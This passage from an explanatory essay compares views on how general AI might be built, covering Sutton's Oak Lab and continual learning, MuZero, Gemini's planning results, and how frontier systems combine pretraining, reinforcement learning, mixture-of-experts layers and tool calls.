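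Sublime (2024), in *The AI Race*, examines three families of AI systems and concludes that deep neural networks have too many limitations to lead to artificial general intelligence, by which he means an agent that would far surpass the most gifted people. He thinks the real dangers lie in the limitations, uses and poor regulation of current models. No result from 2026 meets his definition, so none refutes him. But the limitations of one generation of models have poorly predicted those of the next. GPT-3.5 solved none of the planning tasks on which Gemini 3.1 Pro narrowly beat specialised planners, and both are deep neural networks.

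Sutton's more specific criticism is that a language model's weights do not change while people use it, so whatever it learns in a conversation has to fit into the text it can read at once. Updating the weights after every new example tends to destroy earlier knowledge, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* that Sutton had left his previous company to build an AI that learns in real time. His new company, Oak Lab, aims to do this with a trillion weights and only 20 watts. He calls current deep learning "weak and inefficient", according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*.

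He and his co-founder, Khurram Javed, described two remedies to Sequoia Capital. The first would give each weight its own learning rate, so that a new example substantially changes only a few weights. The second would use generate-and-test within the learning process. The system would keep adding units with random weights, and further training would test whether they are useful. Neither remedy has yet produced a system that rivals language models. Javed also said that storing a trillion weights would probably take more than 20 watts with present memory.

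MuZero learns a model and then plans with it, so Sutton overstated the gap when he told Sequoia that no system in the field does this. Javed's narrower claim, that systems do not plan with abstractions they have discovered themselves, is easier to defend. MuZero predicts the result of one move at a time, while a person arranging a trip can treat a whole flight as a single step.

### What the views predict about cost, transfer and tools

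These views lead to different expectations about a working system. The table gives a rough version of each.

| View | Computation | New tasks | Outside tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| General methods win | Heavy use in learning, search or both | Good performance after enough experience | Useful, but few should be essential |
| Knowledge and many mechanisms | Cheap to run, expensive to build and maintain | Poor performance until someone adds the right part | Essential |
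| General learner with fast skills | High at first, falling with practice | Slow but competent at first | Useful when cheaper than practice |
| World model in place of a language model | High when planning, lower for practised actions | Good wherever the world model is accurate | Less important than the world model |

On planning tasks, Gemini did nearly as well with random names as with meaningful ones, so it must have some ability that does not depend on familiar words. That is hard to explain if every domain needs its own specialised part. But a tool would still have helped to cover Gemini's weaknesses. A system that used Gemini in the four domains where it did better and the planner Scorpion Maidu in the other four would have solved 279 of the 360 tasks, compared with 245 for Gemini alone. This figure is somewhat optimistic, because the system would have to know in advance which one to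 use.

### How developers assemble frontier systems

The leading AI systems of late 2026 combine parts that these views treat as rivals. Companies publish little about their best models, so many of the details come from open models such as DeepSeek's. Developers first train a large network to predict text, code and usually images, which gives it a broad range of human knowledge. They then train it by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. *The next big breakthrough* describes the laboratories' bet that millions of such tasks, in thousands of simulated environments, will produce general problem-solving skills. It estimates that models need about a million times as many examples as people do, but notes that developers pay for training once and spread the cost over billions of sessions.

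Many large models also use only part of the network for each token. In DeepSeek R1, most layers contain 256 small subnetworks called experts, and the model selects eight of them for each token, plus an additional one that it always uses. This sounds like Minsky's society of agents, though the experts need not match subjects a person would recognise. In 2024, the French company Mistral examined one of its own such models and found no obvious assignment of experts to topics such as biology or philosophy.

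The model can reason at length, alone or in a harness, and can call outside programs such as a search engine, a code interpreter or a proof checker. The system can therefore use slow, general search but does not have to do so for every request.

Using outside programs can save a lot of computation. R1 performs about 74 billion arithmetic operations per token. Multiplying two 20-digit numbers by the school method takes 400 single-digit products, so writing one token for each would take about 3 × 10¹³ operations. A request to a calculator program might take 50 tokens, or about an eighth of the computation, and the calculator itself adds a negligible amount. Most of the remaining computation goes into recognising that the problem needs a calculator and writing the request.

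A model can also write the specialised program itself, as in AlphaEvolve and LeanPlan, and that program then runs without the model.
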